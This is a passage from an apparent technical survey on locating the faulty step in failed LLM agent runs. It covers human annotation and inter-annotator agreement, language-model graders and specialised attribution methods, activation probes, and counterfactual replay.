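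The usual reply is that a real repair would have the same effect: if a developer improves the planner, the agent will reach new pages, and its performance there will help determine whether the repair was worthwhile. *SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, takes a similar view. It tests agents with perfect descriptions of visible objects and, separately, with feedback after each action on whether it worked. It compares the resulting gains but treats them as effects of these interventions, not as measures of how important perception and checking are.

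This reply is convincing only if the real repair resembles the substitute. Nguyen and colleagues also tested previews that a language model predicted and described in text. Given tutorials, the agent scored between 51.5% and 54.0% with these predictions and 57.4% with no previews. A developer who saw only the small gain from perfect previews might have built a predictor that made the agent worse.

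Stopping is a partial exception to the objection. *SCOPER* calculates the effect of perfect stopping from records of whether the goal was met after each step of the original runs. If an agent met the goal and then undid its work, an evaluator can tell that the run would have succeeded had the agent stopped earlier. The agent never has to enter a new state, so the result applies directly to the recorded failures.

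## Annotating failed runs by hand

Checkpoints and component substitution measure stages over many runs. To find out what went wrong in one run, someone has to read its log. Researchers also test graders against human labels, so flaws in those labels make the graders' accuracy figures less reliable.

### From a log to a label

Annotators need the task instruction, the complete log, the checker's verdict and, if possible, the checker's reasons. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* received details of the failing tests for each coding run. For agents that work from screenshots, annotators must also see the screen before and after each action. For *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labelled 204 failed desktop runs. In one, the agent had to make a line chart. At step 21, it reasoned that the "Points and Lines" style was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only", and the finished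 chart had no lines. An annotator who saw only the chart, or only the agent's reasoning, could not have known that the failure began with a misread screen.

Annotators follow written rules that specify which step counts as the cause of a failure and how to label predictable borderline cases. For example, search agents try many queries that find nothing, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) treats these as ordinary exploration rather than mistakes. When a search returns misleading results, annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026) blame the search call if the call itself was wrong. Otherwise, they blame the first step that misread or misused the results.

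Annotation rules can also require evidence. In a preliminary study for *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators could mark a step as an error only if they cited a specific conflict, for example with the instruction or an earlier observation. "The agent seems off-track" was not enough. Even so, three trained annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of only 0.54 on which steps contained errors.

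Annotators then practise on a shared set of runs and compare their answers. For the LongRCA benchmark, Zhang, Feng and colleagues used 100 runs to teach annotators how to navigate long logs and record evidence, without changing the definition of a root cause. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 24.7% of the time during practice and 40.3% afterwards. Practice may have helped, but the later runs may also have been easier.

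In the main stage, at least two people should label each run, or each run in a random sample, without seeing each other's answers. They then resolve disagreements by discussion or pass them to someone else. The last task is to remove runs whose cause of failure is still unclear and report how many there were. Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence.

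### Who&When: three experts and 84 hours

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems. One system, Magentic-One, produced 58, and the other 126 came from teams of agents that a program assembled for individual tasks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided the failures among three experts. For each failure, one expert named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the mistake and noted any uncertainty.

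Under the guidelines, the experts had to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, then a mistaken step by that agent. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. Every failure therefore has a label, even if the log gave little basis for it. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. All three experts discussed these until they were persuaded, instead of taking a majority vote. Each expert then checked another's labels, and the group discussed any problems.

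The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the annotation, a total of 84.3 hours or about 27 minutes per failure. For some logs, they had to visit the websites in an agent's browsing history to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Magentic-One's logs on GAIA, a set of real-world questions, were so complex to annotate that the researchers included only 30 of the tasks in the dataset.

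Each failure was first labeled by a single expert, so the dataset cannot show how often two experts would independently choose the same step. A later reviewer could catch clear mistakes, but may not look for a better explanation after reading a plausible one.

### LongRCA: pairs of independent labels

LongRCA provides the missing measurement of annotation time. Its 22 annotators were master's and doctoral students in computer science, and its 1,140 retained failures have a median length of 145 steps. Annotators could consult a language model's summaries of what happened, which did not discuss the cause. They typically took 30 to 40 minutes per run, so the 1,343 valid labels from the main stage represent roughly 670 to 900 hours of work, excluding practice and expert review. Labelling the 49 remaining failures in the earlier 100-task example once would take 22 to 33 hours, at 27 to 40 minutes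 each.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues obtained more than one label for 294 runs, giving 310 pairs of labels to compare. Annotators chose a step and a responsible role, such as the planner or the web-browsing agent. They agreed on the role in 66.1% of pairs.

| | All pairs | Same role | Different role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 310 | 205 | 105 |
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| Within five steps | 50.3% | 67.3% | 17.1% |
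| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |
| Median distance in steps | 5 | 0 | 42 |

Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other, so giving credit for nearby steps resolves only a small part of the disagreement. In most of the others, the annotators were probably blaming different events.

Like the two models in the computer-use audit, people agree much more often on whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs by three desktop agents.

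### The ceiling on a measured score

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any diagnostic tool can appear to perform. Let p be the probability that an annotator finds the correct step. If annotators err independently and almost never make the same mistake, two of them agree only when both are right:

p² ≈ 0.403, so p ≈ 0.63

If an annotator labels about 63% of runs correctly, a perfect tool would match only that share of the annotator's labels and be wrongly marked as mistaken on the other 37%. A tool that was only as accurate as the annotator, and made different mistakes, would match about 40% of the labels.

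*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposes that agreement between annotators approximates the upper bound on a classifier's performance. In the simple model above, however, a tool that performs as well as a human annotator has a score equal to the agreement rate, and the upper bound is the square root of that rate.

These figures are estimates from a limited sample. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures. For 310 pairs, the 95% interval around 40.3% agreement is about 35% to 46%, which puts the ceiling between 59% and 68%.

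The calculation also assumes that every run has one correct step and that all runs are equally difficult. Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time on half of the runs and 29% of the time on the other half. They would still agree on about 40% of runs, but their average accuracy would be 57%, so a perfect tool would score 57%. Shared mistakes also lower the maximum score. If two annotators who were both wrong chose the same step a fifth of the time, p would be 61%.

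A tool's scores can exceed the usual level of agreement between experts if it learns the annotators' habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports this for models that sort brain recordings into normal and abnormal. On one dataset, expert agreement did not limit the models' scores because a single team had labelled the data and the models could learn that team's judgement. A grader trained on one group's failure labels could also score above that level without getting better at finding causes.

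Adjudicated labels should be more accurate than individual ones. Under the original assumptions, both annotators are right on about 40 of every 100 runs, exactly one is right on 46, and neither is right on 13. An expert who always recognised the better label would raise the share of correct labels from 63% to about 87%, and could correct some of the rest by rereading the log. Real experts will do less well. Also, for the 747 of 1,041 runs in LongRCA's main stage that had only one label, reviewers re-examined every run but had no independent second label to compare.

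The available data show no clear gain from adjudication. On the 294 runs with several labels, Zhang, Feng and colleagues scored six automated methods against the adjudicated labels and against randomly chosen individual labels. Under the simple model, the best method's score should rise from 23.5% with individual labels to about 32% with adjudicated ones, but it fell slightly, to 21.8%. The other five also scored slightly lower, possibly because the methods succeed mainly on easy runs, where individual annotators are already right. The same method ranked first in all 10,000 random selections of individual labels, so imperfect labels can still be good enough to identify the better method.

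### Labels that begin with a machine's diagnosis

Some studies report much higher agreement than LongRCA, but their annotators could read a language model's diagnosis before choosing a step.

| Study | Length of runs | Diagnosis shown to annotators | Same step | Same stage or category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Median 145 steps | None | 40.3% | Not reported |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | Mean 29 steps | From three models | 91.2% | 84.0% |
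| *TRAJDEBUG*, coding | Mean 120 steps | From three models | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | At most 50 steps in most runs | From one debugging tool | 85.8% | 94.6% |

The studies also differ in their tasks and the length of their runs, so the table can't show how much of the agreement came from the diagnoses. Two annotators who read the same plausible explanation may both accept it, which is called anchoring. *TRAJDEBUG* tests for this by comparing each model's suggestion with the final label. On customer-service runs, the match rate ranged from 53.2% for GPT-5.4 to 76.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so annotators did not simply copy one model. But a high match rate could mean that the model was right or that its suggestion swayed the annotators. Hiding the suggestions for a random half of the runs would separate these explanations.

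Exclusions also raised the agreement on coding runs. The three annotators began with 110 runs and dropped 24 on which no two of them had chosen the same step. Including those runs lowers pairwise agreement from 66.7% to about 52%.

The last column matters most for estimating the share of failures at each stage. In *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators agreed less often on the stage than on the step. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used five broad categories, and their annotators agreed more often on the category than on the step. One category, "task reasoning and control", covered 110 of the 204 failures. Agreement on the step is therefore a poor predictor of agreement on the stage, and evaluators should measure both.

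Models can also draft every label. Zhao and colleagues did this for their 1,184 failed command-line runs because manual annotation alone would have been too expensive. Two people then reviewed each complete run and finalised the labels, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94. Both worked from the same draft, so these values probably overstate how well they would have agreed without it.

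Reviewers who only accept or reject a draft will often agree by chance. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers made the same decision on 97.4% of draft diagrams of how faults spread. But each accepted about 97% of the drafts, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59.

*ReCast* (2026) labels 1,112 of its 1,496 failures by majority vote of three language models. People reviewed only the other 384. A grader's accuracy on this dataset therefore largely measures its agreement with other language models.

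### Restoring what each agent saw

Annotators can also disagree because the log is incomplete. The logs in Who&When contain the agents' outputs but not the full input each agent received. In the earlier example, where a support agent tells a payment agent to refund $120, such a log might not show whether the payment agent had also received the current policy.

Chen, Wang and colleagues examined all 184 Who&When failures and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them. For one such case, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, which largely removed the ambiguity.

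The TraceElephant dataset records the instructions and messages that each component received, the tool results, and the system's design and code. It contains 220 failures from three systems. Three annotators with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems labelled the failures, discussed uncertain cases until all agreed, then checked one another's work. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. The annotators split the runs evenly among themselves in the first round, so these values may come from a subset that more than one person labelled.

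To measure the value of complete logs, the researchers removed information and asked a grader to recover the human labels:

| Information available to the grader | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |

Missing information reduced accuracy in identifying the faulty step proportionally more than accuracy in identifying the faulty component. A grader can often guess the component from its role, but has to know what the component saw to tell whether a particular decision was wrong. The experiment did not test whether complete logs help people agree. The annotators had used the complete records, so the grader with partial logs had to reproduce judgements based on evidence it lacked. Still, evaluators should save every input by default while the agent runs, because reconstructing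 inputs later is much harder.

### What a disagreement means

Two annotators may attribute the same failure to different steps because one was careless, because the log lacks evidence, or because there is no single right answer. Each cause calls for a different response.

Evaluators can detect carelessness by asking annotators to label some runs twice, some time apart. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another on every dataset except one, which contained many low-quality labels. An annotator who often contradicts their own earlier labels may need clearer rules or more practice.

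Annotators can be consistent and still be wrong, so evaluators also need some cases with a known answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used 30 such cases to test a person who checked image labels. The person never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. Evaluators could similarly insert a known error into an agent run and see whether annotators find it. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good result would not prove that annotators find natural errors equally well.

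If the annotators disagree about what information an agent had, the evaluator should restore the missing inputs and ask them to label the run again. If the inputs can't be recovered, the label should stay "unresolved", because a third annotator could break the tie but would add no new evidence.

Some disagreements remain even when both annotators have the complete log and apply the same definition. The argument by In and colleagues for several valid labels applies to these cases, and the evaluator should keep both labels with their reasons. If the two labeled steps belong to the same stage, the disagreement does not affect the stage shares. If they belong to different stages, the evaluator can calculate the shares both ways and report the range. The evaluator should therefore save the original labels before the annotators discuss the run.

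## Grading failed runs with language models

A person needs roughly half an hour to find the faulty step in one failed run. A language model grader takes seconds or minutes but often picks the wrong step. Researchers usually measure graders by exact step accuracy, the share of runs in which the grader's chosen step matches the human label.

### Four ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested four procedures on Who&When. In the first, the grader receives the task and the whole log at once and names the responsible agent and step. It can see how the run ended, but it has to pick one step out of a long text. In the refund run, the warning at step 8 might lead it to name the payment at step 7 instead of the outdated policy at step 2.

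In the step-by-step procedure, the grader reads one more step each time and decides whether that step is a mistake. The search ends at the first step it flags, so the grader doesn't see whether the agent later repaired the error. The chance of a false alarm also grows with each step before the real fault. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will reach a fault at step 10 in 63% of runs, but a fault at step 40 in only 14%.

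In a binary search, the grader judges which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left. A log of 100 steps requires up to seven judgments, and a single wrong one permanently eliminates the step with the mistake. If each judgment is right 80% of the time, the grader finds that step in about 21% (0.8⁷) of runs that require seven judgments.

In the hybrid procedure, the model first reads the whole log to identify the responsible agent, then checks only that agent's actions, step by step. This gives it fewer sound steps to flag by mistake, but the search fails if it has picked the wrong agent.

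GPT-4o performed poorly as the grader in the 2025 results. The short runs in the table come from automatically assembled teams and have at most 10 steps. The long runs come from Magentic-One and have 5 to 130 steps.

| Procedure | Tokens per long run | Correct agent, long runs | Correct step, long runs | Correct step, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 12.0% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
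| Whole log | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% | 20.3% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% | 20.4% |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% | Not tested |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the responsible agent, but on short runs it found the responsible step less often than random guessing did. The size of that shortfall is uncertain. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the short runs. Random guessing scored 15.1%, and reading the whole log scored between 11.9% and 15.9%, depending on whether GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task. Reading the whole log was about as good as chance, and perhaps slightly worse.

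Binary search uses about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the whole-log procedure, because it reads the log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on. The hybrid uses almost nine times as many tokens as the whole-log procedure. Its advantage over the step-by-step procedure is two or three of the 58 long runs, so the evidence that it works better is weak.

Accuracy fell as the runs got longer, and the first three procedures had close to zero accuracy on runs of 93 to 130 steps. Models trained to reason at length still missed most of the faulty steps in the long runs. With the step-by-step procedure, OpenAI's o1 found 13.8% of them, and DeepSeek R1 found 6.9%.

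### Stronger models and longer runs

Newer models are much better at this task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five commercial models directly in tests published in October 2026:

| Model | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
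| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

These percentages are based on 63 short runs and 28 long ones. On the long runs, the best model found 11 faulty steps and the worst found 7. The 95% interval around the best score runs from 24% to 58%, so the table is little help in choosing a model, although the improvement since 2025 is large enough to be real.

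Graders do much worse on LongRCA, where the median run has 145 steps, than on Who&When. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to compare five existing methods on both datasets. Exact step accuracy was between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When and between 2.8% and 13.2% on LongRCA. ECHO scored highest on LongRCA. It summarises the log at several levels of detail and takes a vote among several model-written analyses.

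The datasets differ in their tasks and agents as well as in length, so length doesn't explain the whole drop. Comparisons within one type of task are more informative. On LongRCA's travel-planning runs, the whole-log procedure found 10.1% of the faulty steps in the third of logs with the least text and 1.3% in the third with the most. All six methods in the study scored lower on the travel-planning logs with the most text than on those with the least. In software repair and web tasks, the pattern varied by method.

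A stronger grader also does better on LongRCA, but its score is still low. On a subset of 200 runs, the whole-log procedure scored 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 17.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Checking each step against rules

A grader reading a log has to track every rule and compare every number itself. AgentRx, the diagnostic system Barke and colleagues built alongside their taxonomy, does some of this work beforehand. A language model first writes constraints that apply to every run, based on any written policy and the tools' schemas, which define what each tool accepts and returns. It then adds constraints specific to the run being diagnosed.

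Each constraint has a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step passes or fails. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint whose test counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with the agent's number. Ordinary code runs tests like this one, and a language model handles those that need judgement. The grader then receives the violations, the evidence for each, and the checklist of failure categories. It names the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, though it can disregard a violation that seems irrelevant.

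The paper's introduction reports a gain of 23.6 percentage points in finding the faulty step. The largest gain in its results tables is 21.8 points, on the retail runs, and the other two sets of runs barely improved:

| Runs | Number | Grader alone | With violations and checklist | Best setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (τ-bench) | 29 | 32.2% | 48.3% | 54.0% |
| Incident response (Flash) | 42 | 80.9% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
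| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 31.8% | 24.2% | 31.8% |

On the incident-response runs, the best setting used the checklist without any constraints. On the full set of web and file runs, no setting did better than the grader alone, and adding the violations made it worse. The retail runs are the only ones with a written policy, which probably explains much of the difference. They are also relatively short. When Barke and colleagues left out web and file runs of more than 50 steps and generated the constraints step by step, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 46.9%, a difference of about one run out of 27. Scores on incident response are high partly because those runs are short, with a median of three steps.

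To estimate the share of failures at each stage, an evaluator needs the grader to identify the category of a failure more than the exact step where it occurred. With AgentRx's best settings, the grader chose the same category as the annotators in about 40% of the retail runs, 60% of the incident-response runs and 37% of the web and file runs. Sorting failures with this grader would therefore put many in the wrong category.

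Some of the grader's apparent errors may reflect disagreement about the correct labels. On the 16 web and file runs where these annotators had chosen the same step as the Who&When annotators, the grader alone scored 56.3%. It scored 31.8% on all 44 runs, which implies about 18% on the other 28. The 16 runs may have been easier, but the two groups of annotators had also disagreed on the rest.

### Tracing an error back to its source

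An error often becomes visible several steps after it happens, which can lead graders to blame a symptom. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by tracing how the steps depend on one another. The grader first writes down how the task should have gone, using the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. It uses none of the steps in between, so the agent's reasoning cannot influence it. It then summarises the log in blocks and selects steps that depart from this expectation.

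Next, the grader labels the relation between pairs of suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it or introduce a new error. In the refund run, the calculation at step 6 builds on the policy from step 2, so the grader removes step 6 from the candidates. For each of the three strongest remaining candidates, the grader judges, without rerunning the agent, whether correcting that step would have led to the right result. Finally, it compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

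FALAT scored 38.0% to 46.0% on the short runs of Who&When and 22.2% to 29.1% on the long ones, depending on which of three grader models it used. CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a graph of causes from the log, scored 27.0% to 37.3% on the short runs and 10.3% to 17.0% on the long ones with the same models. FALAT's layered summaries contributed the most. Without them, its accuracy with GPT-5.4-mini fell by 10.3 points on short runs and 5.0 on long ones.

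FALAT, one of the five existing methods in that comparison, did much worse on LongRCA. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its accuracy fell from at least 30.4% on Who&When to 2.8% on LongRCA, where simply reading the whole log scored 7.6%. Rafi and colleagues warn that processing a log in blocks can miss dependencies between distant steps, and LongRCA has many more of those. The choice of grader also matters, since FALAT scored between 11% and 18% on the 200-run subset with four other models. A method's accuracy on Who&When is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on longer runs or with another model.

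RCTA (Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution), the method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose, is designed for long logs. It works in four stages:

1. A language model summarises each segment of the log and lists steps that may be connected to the failure.
2. The system retrieves the original text of up to 80 of these steps, so the final decision does not rest on summaries.
3. It adds the instruction that each agent had most recently received, if the log contains one.
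4. The grader decides whether the error was already in the instruction or arose when the agent carried it out.

In the earlier example of a support agent that tells a payment agent to refund $120, the retrieved instruction would show the grader that the payment agent only did as it was told.

RCTA reached 24.1% on the full LongRCA dataset, compared with 13.2% for ECHO. It also had the highest exact step accuracy with each of the five grader models tested on the 200-run subset. It scored 27.0% there with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0% by reading the whole log. On long runs, organising the evidence improved accuracy more than switching to a stronger model did. RCTA also lost less accuracy as runs grew longer, falling from 34.8% on runs of up to 63 steps to 23.6% on those of more than 220, while the whole-log procedure fell from 21.4% to 1.9%.

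The source of RCTA's gain is less clear. On the 200-run subset, removing any one of its four components lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6 points, but none of the drops was statistically significant. The retrieved instructions seem to help when an instruction is the root cause. Removing them lowered accuracy by 26.8 points on 41 such runs and did not change it on 39 comparable runs with other root causes. RCTA's prompts also apply LongRCA's own rules for errors that one agent passes to another, so some of its lead may come from using the benchmark's definition. Its lead was smaller on Who&When, where it scored 41.8% and the best other method scored 36.4%.

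RCTA named the responsible role in 51.1% of LongRCA runs, but always naming the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%.

### Small models that score every step

The methods so far use a language model's written answer. StepFinder uses a language model only to convert the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then processes these lists in sequence, both forwards and backwards, and gives every step an error score. The score also depends on how abruptly the run changes at that step and how early the step comes, since later oddities are often consequences of earlier mistakes.

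Such a network needs thousands of labelled examples, far more than people have annotated. Zhu, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 4,168 failed runs, each with a known faulty step, for tasks that are not in the test. Trained on these runs, StepFinder scored 29.6% on the short runs of Who&When and 23.0% on the long ones. The best GPT-4o procedure in the same study scored 20.1% and 7.5%.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* introduces SOAP, which learns from failed runs without labels for which step was at fault. SOAP feeds the runs to an open model and records its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each step. Most steps in a failed run are sound, so the common patterns in these activations mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects some of these patterns and gives high scores to steps that match them poorly.

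The highest score often falls on a late consequence of the error, so SOAP passes some of it back:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the original score of step i, and Bᵢ is an average of the scores of later steps, weighted by how heavily each step draws on step i, as measured by the model's attention weights. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the score moves back. In one run, the original score was highest at the final step, which only restated a wrong answer. After the adjustment, the highest score was four steps earlier, where an agent had misread the structure of a program. The adjustment raised accuracy on short runs from 39.2% to 47.6% with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B.

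SOAP takes its settings, including which patterns to use, from a labelled fifth of each dataset, or about 25 short runs and 12 long ones. "Without step-level labels" is accurate for the learning stage but not for the whole procedure. On the short runs, using the selected patterns instead of the full set raised the score from 12.2% to 39.2% before the adjustment. The selected settings seem to transfer. On a second set of Magentic-One runs, SOAP scored 23.2% when it learned from that set and 21.0% when it learned from the long runs of Who&When.

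StepFinder did much worse in this second study, scoring 15.9% on short runs and 13.3% on long ones. The researchers had replaced its original text encoder with Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on half of the runs, and either choice could have contributed to the drop.

| Method | Models | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | LongRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, 2025 | GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.4% | Not tested |
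| Direct prompting, 2026 | Five commercial models | 42.9–52.4% | 25.0–39.3% | Not tested on the full set |
| FALAT | Three models for Who&When, DeepSeek-V4-Flash for LongRCA | 38.0–46.0% | 22.2–29.1% | 2.8% |
| StepFinder | Small trained network | 29.6% | 23.0% | Not tested |
| SOAP | Two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters | 45.5–47.6% | 28.7–34.5% | Not tested |
| RCTA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% (short and long together) | | 24.1% |

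The rows come from different studies and partly from different test runs, so a difference of a few points means little. On Who&When, cheaper models using the specialised methods score about as well as commercial models prompted directly. None of the methods is clearly better than prompting a strong model directly.

### Information that a model encodes but does not state

SOAP's results suggest that a model's activations contain information about the faulty step even when its written answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested this with linear probes on seven open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. They recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained the probe to distinguish labelled faulty steps from all others. In a new run, they used the probe to score every step and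 took the highest-scoring one as the predicted faulty step.

| | Best prompt for each model | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 11.1–23.8% | 36.5–47.6% | 22.2–38.1% |
| Long runs | 3.6–17.9% | 17.9–28.6% | 10.7–28.6% |

The probe was more accurate than the best of three prompting procedures for every model and both lengths. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap" and tried to close it with a technique they call grafting. They identified attention heads (small components that determine which earlier text a model draws on) that often focused on the faulty step in the training runs. In a new run, they took a vote among these heads to select a step, then strengthened the signal for that step in other heads that influence the written answer. Grafting was more accurate than the best prompting procedure in every case, but usually less accurate than the probe.

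The long-run results rest on only 28 runs, so each run changes accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. For the smallest model, the probe identified the correct step in seven long runs, compared with three for the prompted model. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model received no examples. Part of the gap could come from patterns in the labels, such as mistakes tending to occur early, rather than from information about the error itself. Training a probe only on each step's position would help to separate these explanations, as would giving the prompted model the same labelled examples. So far, the experiment shows that a classifier can predict the labelled step from the activations, but not that the model has identified the mistake.

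Probes and grafting require access to a model's internals, which companies rarely provide for commercial models. Both methods also require labelled runs, which an evaluator could instead use to compare ordinary graders.

### Tolerance, the reference answer and cost

An evaluator who wants to direct a person to the right part of a log may not need the exact step, so studies also report accuracy within a tolerance window, counting an answer as correct if it is close enough to the labeled step. With a window of five steps on either side, FALAT's score on the long runs of Who&When rose from 22–29% to 43–53%. The window can also change which method scores best. In the 2025 tests, the step-by-step procedure found the exact step in long runs more often than the whole-log procedure did, but within five steps the whole-log procedure led 43.1% to 33.6%.

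The window has to suit the length of the run. If answers up to five steps off count as correct, a grader that always names step 5 will be marked correct on every 10-step run. In a run of 145 steps, the same window covers at most 11 steps, or under 8% of the log. Windows are also unsuitable for calculating stage shares, since neighbouring steps can belong to different stages. In the refund run, an answer within two steps of step 4 could be the outdated policy at step 2 or the calculation at step 6.

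A short list of candidate steps may be more useful to a person than a window. StepFinder's top three steps included the labelled one in 60.3% of short runs and 30.5% of long ones. Short runs have at most 10 steps, so three steps picked at random would include the labelled one at least 30% of the time, which makes the 60.3% less impressive.

Evaluators usually know the correct answer to a benchmark task and can give it to the grader, which tends to help on short runs. In the 2025 tests, it raised the step-by-step procedure's score on these runs from 15.3% to 25.5%. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case, but their table shows three exceptions. On short runs, the whole-log procedure's score fell from 13.5% to 12.5%. On long runs, the step-by-step procedure's score fell from 8.8% to 7.0%, and the score for binary search stayed at 6.9%.

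The SOAP study made a broader comparison of nine methods, all using Qwen3.5-9B. On short runs, providing the correct answer raised the scores of seven methods and lowered those of two, including SOAP, which fell from 47.6% to 43.4%. On long runs, three methods improved, three stayed the same and three got worse. The correct answer shows a grader that something went wrong, but many steps in a long log could be responsible. Providing the answer is still sensible for short runs, but for long runs evaluators should test both versions on a sample they have labelled by hand.

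Token use is rarely a reason to choose a less accurate grader. For the 49 remaining failures in the earlier 100-task example, the whole-log procedure would use about 0.8 million tokens and the hybrid about 7.3 million, assuming logs as long as Magentic-One's. A person would need 22 to 33 hours to grade them. RCTA makes one model call for each segment of the log and two more to reach a decision, so an average LongRCA log of 182,000 characters requires at least eight calls. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did not compare the methods using equal amounts of computation, so some of RCTA's advantage may come from the extra computation.

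Speed matters more to a developer who diagnoses thousands of runs a day. StepFinder took 0.6 seconds per short run, compared with 2.9 seconds for GPT-4o with the whole log and 26.2 seconds for the step-by-step procedure. On long runs it was only slightly faster than the whole-log procedure, at 3.6 seconds compared with 3.9.

Running the grader more than once is worth some of the budget in smaller evaluations. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues applied RCTA three times to the same 30 runs, any two repetitions gave the same step for only 50% to 57% of the runs. If two repetitions disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so those runs are good candidates for a person to read.

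## Replaying a run with one step changed

A grader that blames a step is predicting that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently there. Counterfactual replay tests this prediction by changing the step and running the agent again from that point. *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging teams of agents, treats every diagnosis as a hypothesis to test this way.

### The procedure and five kinds of change

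To test step t, an evaluator does the following:

1. Restore the environment to its state sₜ just before the step, and restore the agent's context to match.
2. Change one thing, for example by replacing the action aₜ with a better one.
3. Let the same agent continue alone until the run ends, and have the checker score the result.
4. Repeat all of this k times, because the agent may choose differently each time.
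5. Do the same k times without the change, and compare the two success rates.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines five possible changes. They answer different questions:

| Change at step t | Question |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same agent | Could the agent still have succeeded from here without help? |
| Force a chosen action | Would this particular correction have saved the run? |
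| Replace the observation | Did the agent fail because of what the tool returned? |
| Edit the context | Did something earlier in the agent's instructions or history lead to the mistake? |
| Swap the model from this step on | Would a different model have recovered from the same position? |

In the refund run, redrawing step 4 would show how often the agent opens the current policy by itself. Forcing it to open that policy would show whether doing so is enough. If the evaluator replaced the outdated policy returned at step 2 with the current one, the agent would have the right rule and only need to apply it.

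In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited ordinary conversations by replacing one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the model rewrite its later replies. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one of the replacements raised the final score. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements could be luck. To check this, they also replayed a subset of conversations without any edit, for one of the five models. On average, the edited replays raised the score by more than the unedited ones.

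### Why redrawing an early step looks so effective

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each event depends on earlier events and on chance. Redrawing a step means sampling the agent's choice again, with the agent and its information unchanged.

But the agent also makes every later choice again. In the refund run, suppose the agent's chance of success falls as in the earlier example, from 80% at the start to zero once it has sent the money. Redrawing each step would then give these success rates:

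| Redrawn step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 0% |

Step 1 has as large an effect as any other step, although the agent did nothing wrong there. Restarting from step 1 gives the agent a second chance at all four later mistakes, so we can't locate the error from the size of the effect.

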